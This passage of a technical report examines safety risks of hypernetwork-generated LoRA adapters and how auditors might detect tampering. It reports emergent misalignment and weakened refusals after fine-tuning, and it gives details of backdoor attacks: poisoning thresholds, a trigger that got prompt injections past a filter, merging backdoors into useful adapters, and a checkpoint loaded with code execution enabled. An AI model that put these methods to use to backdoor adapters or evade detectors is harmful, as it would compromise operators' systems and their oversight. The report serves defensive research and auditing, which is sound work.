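Ordinary capability tests can miss damage to a model's safety. *SafeTuneBed* (2025) reports that as the amount of harmful data in LoRA fine-tuning increased, the success rate of attacks rose from 13% with harmless data to over 62% with the most harmful mixture, while accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at about 46%.

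### Narrow data, broad effects

Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models began to give hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions. This is called emergent misalignment. According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), about 20% of GPT-4o's responses were misaligned after this training, as were about 50% of the newer GPT-4.1's. The effect also appeared in the open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B when it was fine-tuned with a rank-32 adapter.

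*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the models stayed well behaved after training on harmless versions of the data, either secure code or the same insecure code presented as educational material. The apparent intention behind the code seems to have mattered more than the code itself, which is mildly reassuring for a company that writes manuals into a model's weights.

Researchers disagree about the mechanism. Fine-tuning might erode the safety training and let older behaviour return, or it might strengthen a direction in the model's activations that corresponds to a malicious persona. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) provides some evidence for the persona explanation. Removing such a direction throughout low-rank fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left them at 4.4%. The model still learned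 the narrow coding skill.

In the same paper, low-rank fine-tuning of a 32-billion-weight model on insecure code activated the malicious persona, but full fine-tuning on identical data did not. An adapter's small size therefore does not rule out broad changes in behaviour, and might even make them more likely.

Later work by Betley and colleagues on "weird generalization" is closer to the case of harmless documents. They fine-tuned a model to give outdated names for bird species. It then answered unrelated questions as if they had been asked in the nineteenth century, for example by citing the telegraph as a major recent invention. Another model, trained on 90 harmless details that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, none of which identified him on its own, adopted his persona. A likely explanation for the first result is that old bird names mostly occur in old books, so making the names more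 probable also makes other features of those books more probable. Similarly, absorbing a compressor manual from 1965 might make an assistant's advice on protective equipment more old-fashioned.

*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) also attributes misalignment to training data that is itself aligned. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) connects misalignment to training a model against its own beliefs. It builds on earlier evidence that training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions can make a model more malicious. Documents that contradict the base model could pose a similar risk, even when the document is right and the model is out of date.

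### Would a generated adapter do the same?

These results deserve to be taken seriously because a generated adapter changes the same kinds of matrices as a fine-tuned one, and in the Internalizer the total change grows with every chunk of text. Generated adapters also have more than enough capacity to affect refusals. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) describes a rank-one change to the weights that substantially raises a model's refusal rate, and subtracting the same direction weakens its safety behaviour. A Doc-to-LoRA adapter has rank 8. Pathmanathan and Huang built their hypernetwork to change this kind of behaviour on purpose, by generating adapters for safety alignment.

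The main argument against such changes is that Doc-to-LoRA's hypernetwork learns to reproduce the base model's own answers with the document in the prompt, whereas fine-tuning on Alpaca teaches a model to reproduce answers from another source. If someone adds a compressor manual to the prompt and then asks for help with a crime, the base model should still refuse, and an adapter that copied its behaviour would refuse too. Similarly, a base model with an old manual in its prompt probably doesn't answer every question as if it were 1965. No one trains the hypernetwork on insecure code or harmful answers either.

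There is some evidence that this training target preserves a model's habits. Mistral 7B tends to give long answers, so its precision on SQuAD was only 0.443 with the passage in its prompt. With a Doc-to-LoRA adapter, precision was 0.447. With Generative Adapter, which learned from reference answers, it rose to 0.652 because the answers became much shorter. Charakorn and colleagues conclude that Doc-to-LoRA preserves the base model's response style. But answer length is a much simpler habit than refusing, and these questions were all about the absorbed passage.

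The argument also depends on which questions the training includes. Suppose the base model refuses a harmful request 98% of the time with the manual in its prompt, and 60% of the time with the adapter (both figures are invented). The divergence is about 0.42, a large error under the formula. Training would correct it if the training questions included the request. Doc-to-LoRA's questions were about educational web pages and reading passages, so such requests would have been rare or absent, and the error would have had little or no effect on the hypernetwork.

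The interference test shows that this gap is real. An adapter made from "You are a useful assistant" halved the model's general-knowledge score, even though the base model keeps that knowledge when the sentence is in its prompt. Training used the right target but didn't apply it to unrelated questions, and there is no obvious reason why refusals would be less affected than factual knowledge.

Rakotonirina and colleagues report more encouraging results for ordinary distillation. They tested adapters for single documents on mathematics, coding, instruction-following and general knowledge. Qwen3-8B kept its original abilities at every adapter size, while full fine-tuning on the same data damaged them badly. The researchers credit the adapters' low rank, which limits how the weights can change. But these adapters were fine-tuned, and the researchers did not test refusals. The SafeTuneBed results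 show that a model can become much less safe while its scores on general tests hold steady.

### Copying the model or copying the text

The Internalizer lacks even the partial protection of the self-distillation target. Its hypernetwork learns to make the model recite a document in response to the instruction "Reproduce the document." In simplified notation, with p_H(c) again the base model with the generated adapter attached, the objective is:

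minimise −Σ_t log p_H(c)( c_t | instruction, c_<t )

Here c_t is the document's token at position t and c_<t is the text before it. Unlike Doc-to-LoRA's objective, this one has no term for the base model's own answers. An adapter scores better on it by making the document's exact words more likely as the assistant's reply, regardless of what the base model would have said.

Devine and colleagues deliberately avoided self-distillation because, they argue, "a weak teacher controls what is internalized". If the base model misreads a table, the adapter learns the misreading. This is a fair criticism about accuracy, but the base model is also the source of the behaviour an operator wants to keep. Developers could combine the two objectives by training on the document's text for facts and on the base model's own answers for unrelated questions and harmful requests.

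Devine and colleagues measured only how well the model reproduced documents, so the effect on other behaviour is unknown. Their results for overlong documents do show that an adapter can severely disrupt a model. On documents of 16,384 tokens, perplexity (roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between at each step) was 4.1 for the base model and 2,276 with the adapter attached. An adapter that merely failed to store the document would have left perplexity near 4, but this one made the model much worse at predicting text.

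Even training a model on another model's refusals can make it less safe. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that student models trained on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini became less safe and less accurate in mathematics. One suspected cause is that about a third of the refusals were nuanced replies on the border between helpful and harmful, which earlier work had linked to weaker safety.

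Using the model's own answers helps, but the details matter. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared ways of making reasoning models safer without making them worse at reasoning. The best method sampled answers from the model in its current state during training. Answers that the model had written earlier were less suitable, because they no longer matched what it would say. Doc-to-LoRA uses answers recorded in advance from the base model, so it falls on the weaker side of this comparison. (The comparison used full fine-tuning, so it may not apply to adapters.)

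### An experiment that would settle it

Existing tests would be enough to measure the effect on refusals. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) uses a suitable method. It measures how often a model rejects the harmful requests in the AdvBench set before and after LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly. It also uses ToxiGen, a test of toxic language about social groups, and TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions.

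An experiment on generated adapters could start with 100 harmless documents, including manuals, encyclopaedia articles, old books and the one-line assistant prompt. Researchers would run the same tests on one base model under several conditions:

| Condition | Purpose of the comparison |
|---|---|
| Base model alone | Gives the normal refusal rate |
| Document in the prompt | Shows the behaviour that distillation should copy |
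| Generated adapter | Measures the effect in question |
| Adapter distilled from the same document | Shows whether the hypernetwork adds to the effect |
| Adapter trained to predict the document's text | Shows whether the training objective matters |
| Random adapter of the same size | Shows the effect of any disturbance to the weights |
| Only the part that all Doc-to-LoRA adapters share | Shows whether the document matters at all |

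The tests should also include a model fine-tuned on the Dolly dataset, since that fine-tuning is known to weaken refusals. If the tests did not detect that change, a negative result for generated adapters would mean little.

*Knowingly Wrong* cites evidence that a model can behave well in general tests but misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data. Tests of a model with the compressor manual attached should therefore include dangerous requests about pressure equipment as well as the standard ones. They should also include harmless requests that sound dangerous, because an adapter could make a model refuse questions it should answer, such as a mechanic asking how to release the pressure in a tank safely.

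This would take little compute. Doc-to-LoRA can generate 100 adapters in about a minute, and the base models are small enough to run on one processor. Putting the 330 requests from Qi and colleagues to each adapted model would give 33,000 answers for each condition that uses a document.

The result would also show who has to fix the problem. If the shared part of the adapters lowered refusals by itself, the developer could fix this by retraining the hypernetwork once, with harmful requests and the base model's refusals among the training examples. If the effect varied between documents, a company would have to test every new adapter before using it, which would take far longer than generating the adapter.

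## What if the adapter file or the hypernetwork is compromised?

An attacker who supplies an adapter file can put almost any behaviour into it, and one who alters the hypernetwork can affect every adapter it generates afterwards. Both have more power than someone who can only plant text in a document and rely on the hypernetwork to turn it into harmful weights. Researchers have built backdoors into adapter files and measured how well they work. There appears to be no published attack on a hypernetwork that generates adapters for a language model, so the hypernetwork risks described below are mostly inferred.

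| Attacker | What the attack can reach | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a document | Requests that use that document's adapter | Correcting the document and generating a new adapter |
| Supplies an adapter file | Requests that use that file | Detaching the file |
| Alters the hypernetwork | Every adapter generated from then on | Replacing the hypernetwork and generating all those adapters again |

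### Adapters from someone else

Some systems never create an adapter file. The example code in Sakana AI's *Doc-to-LoRA (D2L)* (2026), the README of the project's public repository, generates an adapter in memory and removes it with a reset command. Files become a risk once a company stores adapters for reuse or accepts them from others. For example, the compressor's supplier might offer customers a ready-made adapter along with the manual.

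The company could not easily tell from the weights whether the supplier had generated this adapter from the manual or trained it on something else, so evidence from fine-tuned adapters applies directly to this attack. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) assumes the same situation, in which a third party distributes an adapter that behaves normally until a trigger appears, and the recipient can examine only the weights.

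Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how much poisoned data such a backdoor needs. The adapters turned Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a small open model, into a filter that labels each prompt as harmless or as an attempted prompt injection. Lelle added injection attempts labeled "benign" to 546 ordinary training examples. Each of these attempts began with the trigger, a citation of a particular internet standard.

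Ten poisoned examples had no effect. With 19, the trigger got 56% of injection attempts past the filter. With 23, about 4% of the original training set, it got 92% past, and with 25 it got all of them past. Accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7% both with no poisoned examples and with 25, so a normal test would not have revealed the poisoning. A version of the model with 7 billion weights needed 15 poisoned examples to reach 96%.

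These thresholds matter most when an attacker slips examples into someone else's training data, because a malicious supplier who trains the whole file has no reason to limit poisoned examples to 4%.

Lelle's backdoor worked every time at rank 32, but at rank 8, 25 poisoned examples gave a success rate of 53%. Doc-to-LoRA also generates a rank 8 adapter from a single chunk, but its adapter for the whole compressor manual would have rank 32.

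The backdoor also responded to phrases that were not in its training data. With 50 poisoned examples, other citations from the same series of standards worked 96% of the time, while similar citations of other organisations' standards worked 17% of the time. Llama 3.2 1B learned a different part of the same trigger. In the two adapters that learned the backdoor, phrases beginning with "per", the first word of the citation, got 84% to 90% of injection attempts past the filter. A second trigger, made up mostly of common English words, worked only in its original form and in close variants. A defender who guesses roughly what a trigger looks like therefore still can't predict which phrases will set off the backdoor.

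### Two detectors and a simpler check

Lelle's behavioural detector puts test phrases in front of known injection attempts and checks whether any phrase lets unusually many through. Lelle tried it on 30 backdoored adapters and four clean ones. When the test phrases included other citations from the same series as the trigger, it flagged every backdoored adapter and no clean ones. Without related phrases, it found 25 or 26 of the 30, depending on the statistic, and missed only weaker backdoors. It did worse on the trigger made of common words. Without related phrases, one statistic could not separate three backdoored adapters from a clean one, and the other clearly flagged only two of the three.

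The weight-based detector measures how much the size of BA varies across the 196 matrices that the adapter changes, without running the model. On the 1.5-billion-weight model, this measure separated all 30 backdoored adapters from the four clean ones. It failed on the 7-billion-weight model because the random starting point of training affected the sizes more than the poison did. Lelle tried 19 statistics there, and the best one detected 9 of 19 backdoored adapters.

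Neither detector would be easy to use on the maintenance assistant's adapters. The behavioural detector looked for a single wrong label, "benign", but a model with a compressor adapter could give many different wrong answers. The weight-based detector needs a separate threshold for each rank. Lelle's threshold for rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32. The rank of a generated adapter depends on the length of the document, so the company would need several thresholds.

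A company that has the manual and the same hypernetwork can check a supplier's generated adapter more simply, by generating its own and comparing the two files. Given the design, the files should match apart from rounding if both parties use the same settings, because generating an adapter involves no random training. By then the company has its own adapter and no longer needs the supplier's. The comparison also can't reveal a compromised hypernetwork, because both files would contain the same problem.

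### Merging a backdoor into useful adapters

An attacker doesn't have to train a new backdoor for every adapter. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRATK*, trained an adapter that contained only a backdoor, then merged it with existing useful adapters by arithmetic, with no further training. Depending on the backdoor, the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, give hostile answers or refuse to help. These are the averages for Llama 3.1 8B with one of their two recommended merging methods:

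| Purpose of the useful adapter | Score before merging | Score after merging | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 87.5% | 84.8% | 95.8% |
| Medical questions | 65.0% | 62.7% | 98.0% |
| Programming problems | 43.7% | 34.9% | 99.6% |

The merged commonsense adapters still scored well above the base model's 70.4%, so people would have a reason to download them. Training the useful adapters further on the backdoor data, instead of merging, lowered the commonsense score to 41.3%.

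Merging did not always preserve the backdoor this well. With the simplest method, the backdoor worked only 55% of the time in the commonsense adapters. The method in the table kept it working 83% of the time for Mistral 7B with a different type of trigger.

The backdoors were stored mainly in the feed-forward matrices. When Liu and colleagues removed those matrices from a backdoored adapter, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 0%, while removing any of the other matrices made no difference. Lelle similarly found that in Qwen 2.5 1.5B, replacing the output of the down-projections in four neighbouring layers with that of a clean adapter reduced the trigger's success rate from 73% to 3%. Adapters from Doc-to-LoRA and the Internalizer change only the base model's feed-forward matrices, but this restriction offers no obvious protection against backdoors.

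Nobody seems to have tested merging a backdoor into a generated adapter. The arithmetic would be the same, but Derehag found that Doc-to-LoRA adapters interfere badly with one another, so a hidden addition might spoil enough answers about the compressor for someone to notice. But a company that merges the adapters for several documents to save space could include a bad file, and nobody could separate it out afterward.

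*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) found that individually harmless adapters can make a model unsafe when combined, so checking each file separately is not enough.

### One hypernetwork for every document

Someone who alters the hypernetwork's weights, φ, can change the adapter H(c) generated from every document c, including documents not yet written, whereas someone who writes a document controls only that one c.

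If the company noticed a strange answer, corrected the manual and generated a new adapter, the new adapter could have the same hidden behaviour. Detaching all adapters would restore normal behaviour, because the base model would still be intact. But the company would have to find and replace every adapter that the altered hypernetwork had made, and to do so it would need records of which hypernetwork version made each one.

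An altered hypernetwork could put the same backdoor into every adapter, with a trigger that appears in users' questions. It could also generate normal adapters from most documents and a harmful one only when a document contains a certain phrase. Testing it on a sample of ordinary manuals would then find nothing wrong. (Both possibilities are inferences from the design.)

An attacker could add a backdoor to a published hypernetwork by training it further, rather than training one from scratch, and then offer the result as an improved version. Wen and colleagues improved the published Doc-to-LoRA hypernetwork just by training it further.

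In *How to Backdoor HyperNetwork in Personalized Federated Learning?*, Lai, Phan and colleagues (2022) planted a backdoor in a network that generates weights, although it generated only small image classifiers. This central hypernetwork produced a separate classifier for each of 100 participants, who trained together without sharing their pictures. The attackers controlled some of the participants and sent manipulated training updates.

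With one compromised participant, the trigger made the classifiers mislabel pictures 44% of the time on average, and with 20 the rate rose to 76%. Accuracy on normal pictures was about six percentage points lower than with a clean hypernetwork, but the operator would have had no clean version to compare it with.

Even with a defence that limited each participant's influence, a single compromised participant was enough to put the backdoor in ten honest participants' classifiers, where the trigger worked more than 40% of the time. This is good evidence that a backdoor in φ can spread through the weights a hypernetwork generates, but weak evidence about how easily someone could attack Doc-to-LoRA. Doc-to-LoRA's training doesn't accept updates from outside participants, and its input is a document instead of a short list of numbers for each participant.

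### The Internalizer's shared parts

Part of every adapter from the Internalizer is independent of the document. The hypernetwork generates a rank-16 block for each chunk of text, then appends another rank-16 block that it computes from its own weights alone. In simplified notation, the change to a matrix is

ΔW = α ( B₁A₁ + … + B_kA_k + B_sA_s )

where k is the number of chunks, α is a fixed scaling factor and B_sA_s is the shared block. Devine and colleagues added this block to hold general corrections that every adapter needs, so that the blocks for the separate chunks don't have to repeat them. It accounts for half of the adapter's rank when a document has up to 512 tokens, and a ninth when it has 4,096.

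If someone altered the weights that produce the shared block, the same change would enter every adapter for that base model. This change should be easier to find than one triggered only by certain documents, because the shared block ought to be identical in every adapter from the same version of the hypernetwork. An operator could test the block once and compare later adapters with the tested copy.

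The Internalizer also has at least about 90% of its weights in a trunk shared by all base models. Thin entry and exit layers connect the trunk to each model.

In a test on 64-token documents, Devine and colleagues froze a trunk they had trained with small models and trained only the new layers for DeepSeek v4 Flash. The resulting adapters passed 90% accuracy, while a hypernetwork trained from scratch had not passed 75% after the same number of steps. Most of what the trunk had learned evidently carried over to the much larger model.

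A backdoor in the trunk might also carry over to other models, because Devine and colleagues hope to move the trunk to models with trillions of weights. Tampering during the early training, which takes little compute, could eventually affect several large models. But the exit layers for each new model would learn from clean documents and might not turn a malicious pattern in the trunk into the same behaviour. Devine and colleagues also trained the full Internalizer's trunk further with DeepSeek v4 Flash, and this extra training could weaken a backdoor.

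### Poisoning the hypernetwork's training data

An attacker without access to a hypernetwork's files might still be able to change it by poisoning its training text. Charakorn and colleagues trained Doc-to-LoRA on about 900 million tokens of web text. Devine and colleagues used a public collection of text from PDFs, and they describe filtering it for English but not for hostile content. Anyone can publish a web page or a PDF, although getting it into a particular training collection is harder.

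Nobody knows how many poisoned texts this would take, and studies of other kinds of training suggest very different numbers. If the number needed is fixed, the 250 documents that planted a backdoor in ordinary language models would be 0.008% of Doc-to-LoRA's 3.2 million passages. If the share needed is fixed instead, the 4% from Lelle's experiment would be about 130,000 passages.

Doc-to-LoRA's training method also makes poisoning harder. Its hypernetwork learns to match the base model's answers, so a poisoned page can teach it something harmful only by first changing those answers. The Internalizer's training target is the document itself, so the author of a poisoned PDF directly controls one training example. It is less clear what the attacker would gain, since the hypernetwork is only learning to copy documents accurately.

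Someone who can alter the recorded answers can get around Doc-to-LoRA's obstacle. In its README, Sakana AI advises people who want to repeat the main experiment to download the training data, which is faster than regenerating it. A tampered copy of that data could contain any answers the attacker wanted, and every hypernetwork trained on it would learn from them.

### Loading a hypernetwork can run code

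An attacker can also exploit the way software loads a hypernetwork, without planting anything in its weights. Doc-to-LoRA's trained hypernetwork is stored in a file called a checkpoint. The README's example, in a copy from 25 May 2026, loads this file with PyTorch, a neural network library, using the setting `weights_only=False`. A PyTorch file can contain both numbers and commands for rebuilding software objects, and with this setting the program runs those commands as it loads the file.

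A malicious checkpoint could therefore run code on the company's server before the assistant had processed any documents. That code would have the same permissions as the program that loaded it, so it might be able to copy confidential manuals or replace stored adapters. The hypernetwork could still work perfectly afterwards, in which case testing the assistant's answers would not reveal the intrusion.

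Nothing suggests that Sakana AI's checkpoint is malicious, and users who follow the README download it from the company's Hugging Face account. The risk is that an attacker takes over that account, or that someone publishes an altered checkpoint elsewhere. By May 2026, the repository had 89 forks, which are copies that their owners can change. Each would contain the same loading example unless its owner had removed it.

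Setting `weights_only` to `True` would block most of these commands. So would storing the weights in safetensors, a file format that holds numerical data and can't carry code. The example might need other changes first, because it rebuilds the whole model from this one file, which suggests that the file contains settings as well as weights. Neither precaution would stop a backdoor in the weights, since a backdoored hypernetwork is still a valid set of numbers.

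## Can an auditor find out what a deployed model has absorbed?

An auditor who holds the source documents and the hypernetwork should be able to confirm where an adapter came from. With the adapter file alone, current methods can flag some kinds of tampering but can't list what the file contains. An auditor with only the running model has to ask it questions, and may never ask about the right subject. Researchers developed nearly all of these methods on fine-tuned adapters, and no one appears to have published an audit of a generated one.

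### Generating the adapter again

Suppose an inspector hears that the maintenance assistant recommended 16 bar, and the company has kept the manual, the hypernetwork and its settings. The inspector can generate a new adapter from the manual and compare it with the one in service. As with a supplier's file, the two should match if the settings are the same.

The inspector should compare the products BA, since different pairs of A and B can have the same product:

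difference = ‖B₁A₁ − B₂A₂‖ / ‖B₁A₁‖

A result of 0 means the two adapters change the model identically, and a result of 1 means the difference between their changes is as large as the first adapter's change.

Two copies may still differ slightly even if nobody has tampered with either. Computers round the result of each step, so the order in which a processor adds numbers can change the total. In bfloat16, a two-byte format common in language models, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding 1 + 1 first and then 256 gives 258. Different processors split long sums differently, and the resulting discrepancies pass through the base model's layers before they reach the hypernetwork.

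The generation mode may also matter. Doc-to-LoRA can generate an adapter's layers all at once or one at a time. In principle both modes should produce the same adapter, but their scores on long documents differ slightly, which suggests that the adapters were not quite identical. No one appears to have published a measurement of how much adapters differ between machines or modes.

The inspector therefore has to measure a tolerance, for example by generating adapters from the same hundred documents on both machines. The inspector also needs to know how much an adapter changes when someone edits the text. Changing 16 to 10 alters one or two tokens out of 27,000. If that edit changes the adapter less than switching processors does, the inspector can confirm that the adapter came from the manual, but not which version.

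Chunking makes the comparison sharper, because the inspector can compare the compressor adapter's four blocks one by one. If three match and the last doesn't, the discrepancy is in the last ten pages. (This follows from the design and is untested.)

If nobody recorded which document produced the adapter, the inspector can search for it by generating an adapter from each document in an archive. At half a second per adapter, an archive of 10,000 documents takes less than an hour and a half.

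A match identifies the source document but doesn't rule out a fault in the hypernetwork. The adapter may also have lost the pressure figure, which an auditor could discover only by questioning the model.

### Looking for patterns in the weights

An inspector who has only the adapter file can look for statistical patterns in its numbers. Most methods start with singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into rank-1 pieces, each with a strength called its singular value. The 4-by-4 example in the first section has one piece, with a singular value of about 3.16. A rank-4 adapter has up to four pieces. If all four are equally strong, each makes up 25% of the total strength, but if their strengths are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the first makes up 70%.

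Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, use this concentration to find backdoors. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters*.) They reason that a simple rule, such as printing a fixed word whenever a trigger appears, should occupy a few strong directions. For each of the four attention matrices in one late layer, they compute five numbers:

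- the largest singular value
- the norm of the whole change
- the largest singular value's share of the total
- the entropy of the shares, which is low when a few pieces dominate
- the kurtosis of the entries, which is high when a few entries are extreme

A simple statistical classifier turns these 20 numbers into a score. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tried it on adapters for three base models with two to three billion weights each. For each model, they calibrated the classifier on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters, then tested it on 50 new adapters of each kind. It classified all 300 test adapters correctly.

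The test backdoors used the same two kinds of trigger as the calibration set, so the perfect score is weak evidence that the classifier would catch backdoors with other kinds. The classifier needs to be recalibrated for each family of base models. It was not tested against an attacker who knows how it works and spreads the malicious change more evenly. Lelle's weight-based detector worked on a small model but failed on one with 7 billion weights.

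Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, also tried to identify an adapter's purpose. Paul made 38 adapters for one 3-billion-weight model. Ten came from ordinary training on good answers. Most of the others came from direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. Paul reversed the preferences, so the model learned to favour harmful or unhelpful answers. Another ten came from a procedure that writes a chosen direction into the weights by arithmetic, without training.

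Paul's classifier relied mainly on how far each adapter's leading directions differed from those of an average healthy adapter. It separated healthy from altered adapters perfectly and distinguished the two kinds of reversed preference. However, the tests included only two to five adapters of each kind. When Paul calibrated the classifier on DPO adapters and tested it on the arithmetic ones, it rated every arithmetic adapter healthier than every DPO adapter. This ranking may be misleading, because the arithmetic adapters made the model produce incoherent text.

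The scores were also somewhat related to behaviour. On the 330 harmful requests from Qi and colleagues, the model complied 26.6% of the time when it used adapters trained to favour harmful answers and 11.2% of the time when it used healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the rank correlation between the classifier's score and harmful compliance was 0.72. Most of this correlation came from the gap between healthy and altered adapters, so the score is a poor guide to how harmful an altered adapter is.

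### Screening adapters without producing any output

Some people make adapters that specialise an image model in producing child sexual abuse material (CSAM). An auditor can't test one by generating images, because even the attempt is illegal in the United States and some other countries, so researchers need methods that don't involve generating any.

In *Evaluation without Generation*, Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) attach the adapter to the image model and run the model on random noise without a prompt. They record its internal activations but never convert the result into a picture. A classifier then takes the average activations as input.

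Authorised organisations gave the researchers access to CSAM adapters for three base models: 18 for one, 34 for another and 74 for the third. The researchers compared these with about 1,000 other adapters from CivitAI, a public sharing site. In tests that repeatedly held back part of the sample, the classifier found all of the CSAM adapters. It wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the adapters for ordinary images on two base models and 4.21% on the third.

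These are good results from a small sample. A detector that missed 15% of such adapters would still find all 18 about one time in twenty. CivitAI's users train hundreds of thousands of adapters in a month, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would leave people with thousands to review. Suriyakumar and colleagues did not cover adapters that become harmful only when someone merges or combines them.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested one easy way to disguise an adapter, which is to rescale every layer to the same size. Adapters for adult content on CivitAI tended to have larger weights, and a classifier that worked directly from the weights partly relied on this. Accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing. Rescaling lowered the weight classifier's AUC from 0.920 to 0.832, while the activation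 method's AUC rose from 0.924 to 0.943.

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute examine an adapter's weights without running the model. They take the strongest component of each adapted matrix and keep only its output direction, because A determines when an adapter acts and B determines what it adds. An uploader can change the trigger word or rescale the adapter, but what the adapter adds must stay roughly the same for it to work.

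For legal and ethical reasons, Africa and colleagues tested only harmless substitutes, chiefly adapters trained on synthetic faces of different apparent ages. Detection achieved an AUC of 0.976 on 957 adapters in seven subject categories. The AUC for distinguishing child, youth and adult faces was 0.993, but it fell to 0.83 when the adapter had learned to show the age only in response to a trigger word. A detector trained on age made no confident mistakes on 627 adapters about other subjects.

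The method has not been tested on real CSAM adapters, on stacked adapters, or on adapters that change only the part of the model that processes the prompt. Africa and colleagues also found two moderately effective ways to evade it, but they withhold the details.

Qiu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models*, work from the input side instead. They search for prompts to which the adapter responds strongly, then generate images from the best candidates. The last step rules the method out for CSAM, but an inspector could legally do something similar with a document adapter. For an activation vector z, the strength of the response is

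‖BAz‖² = Σ_j σ_j² (v_j · z)²

where σ_j are the singular values and v_j the matching input directions. The inspector could run thousands of candidate questions through the base model, compute this quantity for each, and examine the assistant's answers to the questions with the strongest response. Nobody seems to have tried this on generated adapters.

### Why these detectors may not transfer

Neither language-model detector can run on a Doc-to-LoRA adapter without modification, because both use attention matrices and Doc-to-LoRA changes only the down-projection in the feed-forward step. The Internalizer also leaves the attention matrices unchanged. Someone would have to rebuild the detectors for other matrices and calibrate them on a collection of clean and malicious generated adapters, and no such collection appears to exist. Paul concludes that a detector needs separate calibration for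 each training method, so adapters generated by a hypernetwork would need their own.

Yang and colleagues provide direct evidence that generated adapters look different from fine-tuned ones. They compared adapters produced for the same SQuAD passages by two hypernetworks and by two kinds of fine-tuning, one that trained the model to predict the passage's text and one that trained it to answer questions about the passage.

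| Base model | Method | Average norm | Average cosine | Energy in one direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Doc-to-LoRA | 30.2 | 0.144 | 15.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | SHINE | 209.4 | 0.888 | 88.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuned on text | 5.6 | 0.005 | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on text | 8.5 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Fine-tuned on questions | 3.5 | 0.014 | 1.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned on questions | 6.1 | 0.025 | 2.6% |

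To compute the cosine, Yang and colleagues write all the weight changes in an adapter as one long vector x. For adapters i and j,

c_ij = ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ / ( ‖x_i‖ ‖x_j‖ )

where ⟨x_i, x_j⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. A cosine of 1 means that two adapters point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. The table gives the average over pairs made by the same method.

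The energy figure is the largest share of the adapters' total squared length that lies along any single direction. For example, two tiny adapters, (3, 1) and (3, −1), have a cosine of 8/10, or 0.8. Their squared lengths add up to 20, of which 18 lies along the first axis, so the energy share is 90%.

The two measures are closely related. For N adapters of equal length with the same cosine c between every pair, the energy share is c + (1 − c)/N, which is almost exactly c when N is large. SHINE's 0.888 and 88.8% are therefore the same finding. The two hypernetworks used different base models, so the table can't show why SHINE's figures are so much higher than Doc-to-LoRA's.

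One reading of these figures is discouraging for an auditor. If most of every SHINE adapter is the same, a detector that examines the whole adapter mainly measures what the hypernetwork puts into all of them. The compressor adapter would look much like one made from a cookery book, and the 16-bar line would account for only a small part of the small difference between them.

But the part that differs is still large in absolute terms. Suppose each SHINE adapter is the sum of a shared vector and a part specific to its document, all at right angles to one another. Then the document's part makes up 11.2% of the adapter's squared length. Its length is therefore about a third of the adapter's, or about 70, which is many times the length of a whole fine-tuned adapter. An auditor can also estimate the shared vector by averaging adapters from known documents, and then subtract it. In the tiny example,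 this removes (3, 0) and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are easy to tell apart.

A strong shared component may also help auditors, because it makes outliers easy to spot. If a supplier passed off a fine-tuned adapter as the output of SHINE, its norm might be 6 instead of 209, and it would probably have little of the shared direction. An auditor could reject it without knowing anything about compressors.

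This would catch a crude substitution, but not a bad document processed by a hypernetwork that has not been tampered with. It could also miss a small addition to a genuine adapter. If an attacker added a change of norm 6.1 at right angles to a SHINE adapter of norm 209.4, the cosine between the old and new versions would be 0.9996. Regenerating the adapter would show a difference of about 3%, which the inspector could detect if rounding causes a smaller difference.

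The table also shows that the regeneration check could produce false matches. If an inspector counted any cosine similarity above 0.85 as a match, a typical pair of SHINE adapters from unrelated passages would pass.

### Several documents in one adapter

Merging several documents into one adapter makes each document harder to trace. Yang and colleagues' method averages the hypernetwork's intermediate vectors across documents and adds a learned correction. The hypernetwork's last stage then turns the result into a single adapter, which has no separate block for the compressor manual that an auditor could compare.

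Merging also weakens the evidence from questions. These are F1 scores on SQuAD, out of 100:

| Documents in the adapter | Doc-to-LoRA, Gemma 2 2B | SHINE, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.8 | 56.8 |
| 2 | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| 5 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| 10 | 21.0 | 30.2 |

On a larger set of passages, Doc-to-LoRA scored 13.0 with 50 documents in one adapter, barely above Gemma's 10.6 with no document. An inspector who asks about the compressor and gets a vague answer therefore can't conclude that the manual is absent. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that merging may make it harder to trace information to its source and to remove selected information, but they did not test either.

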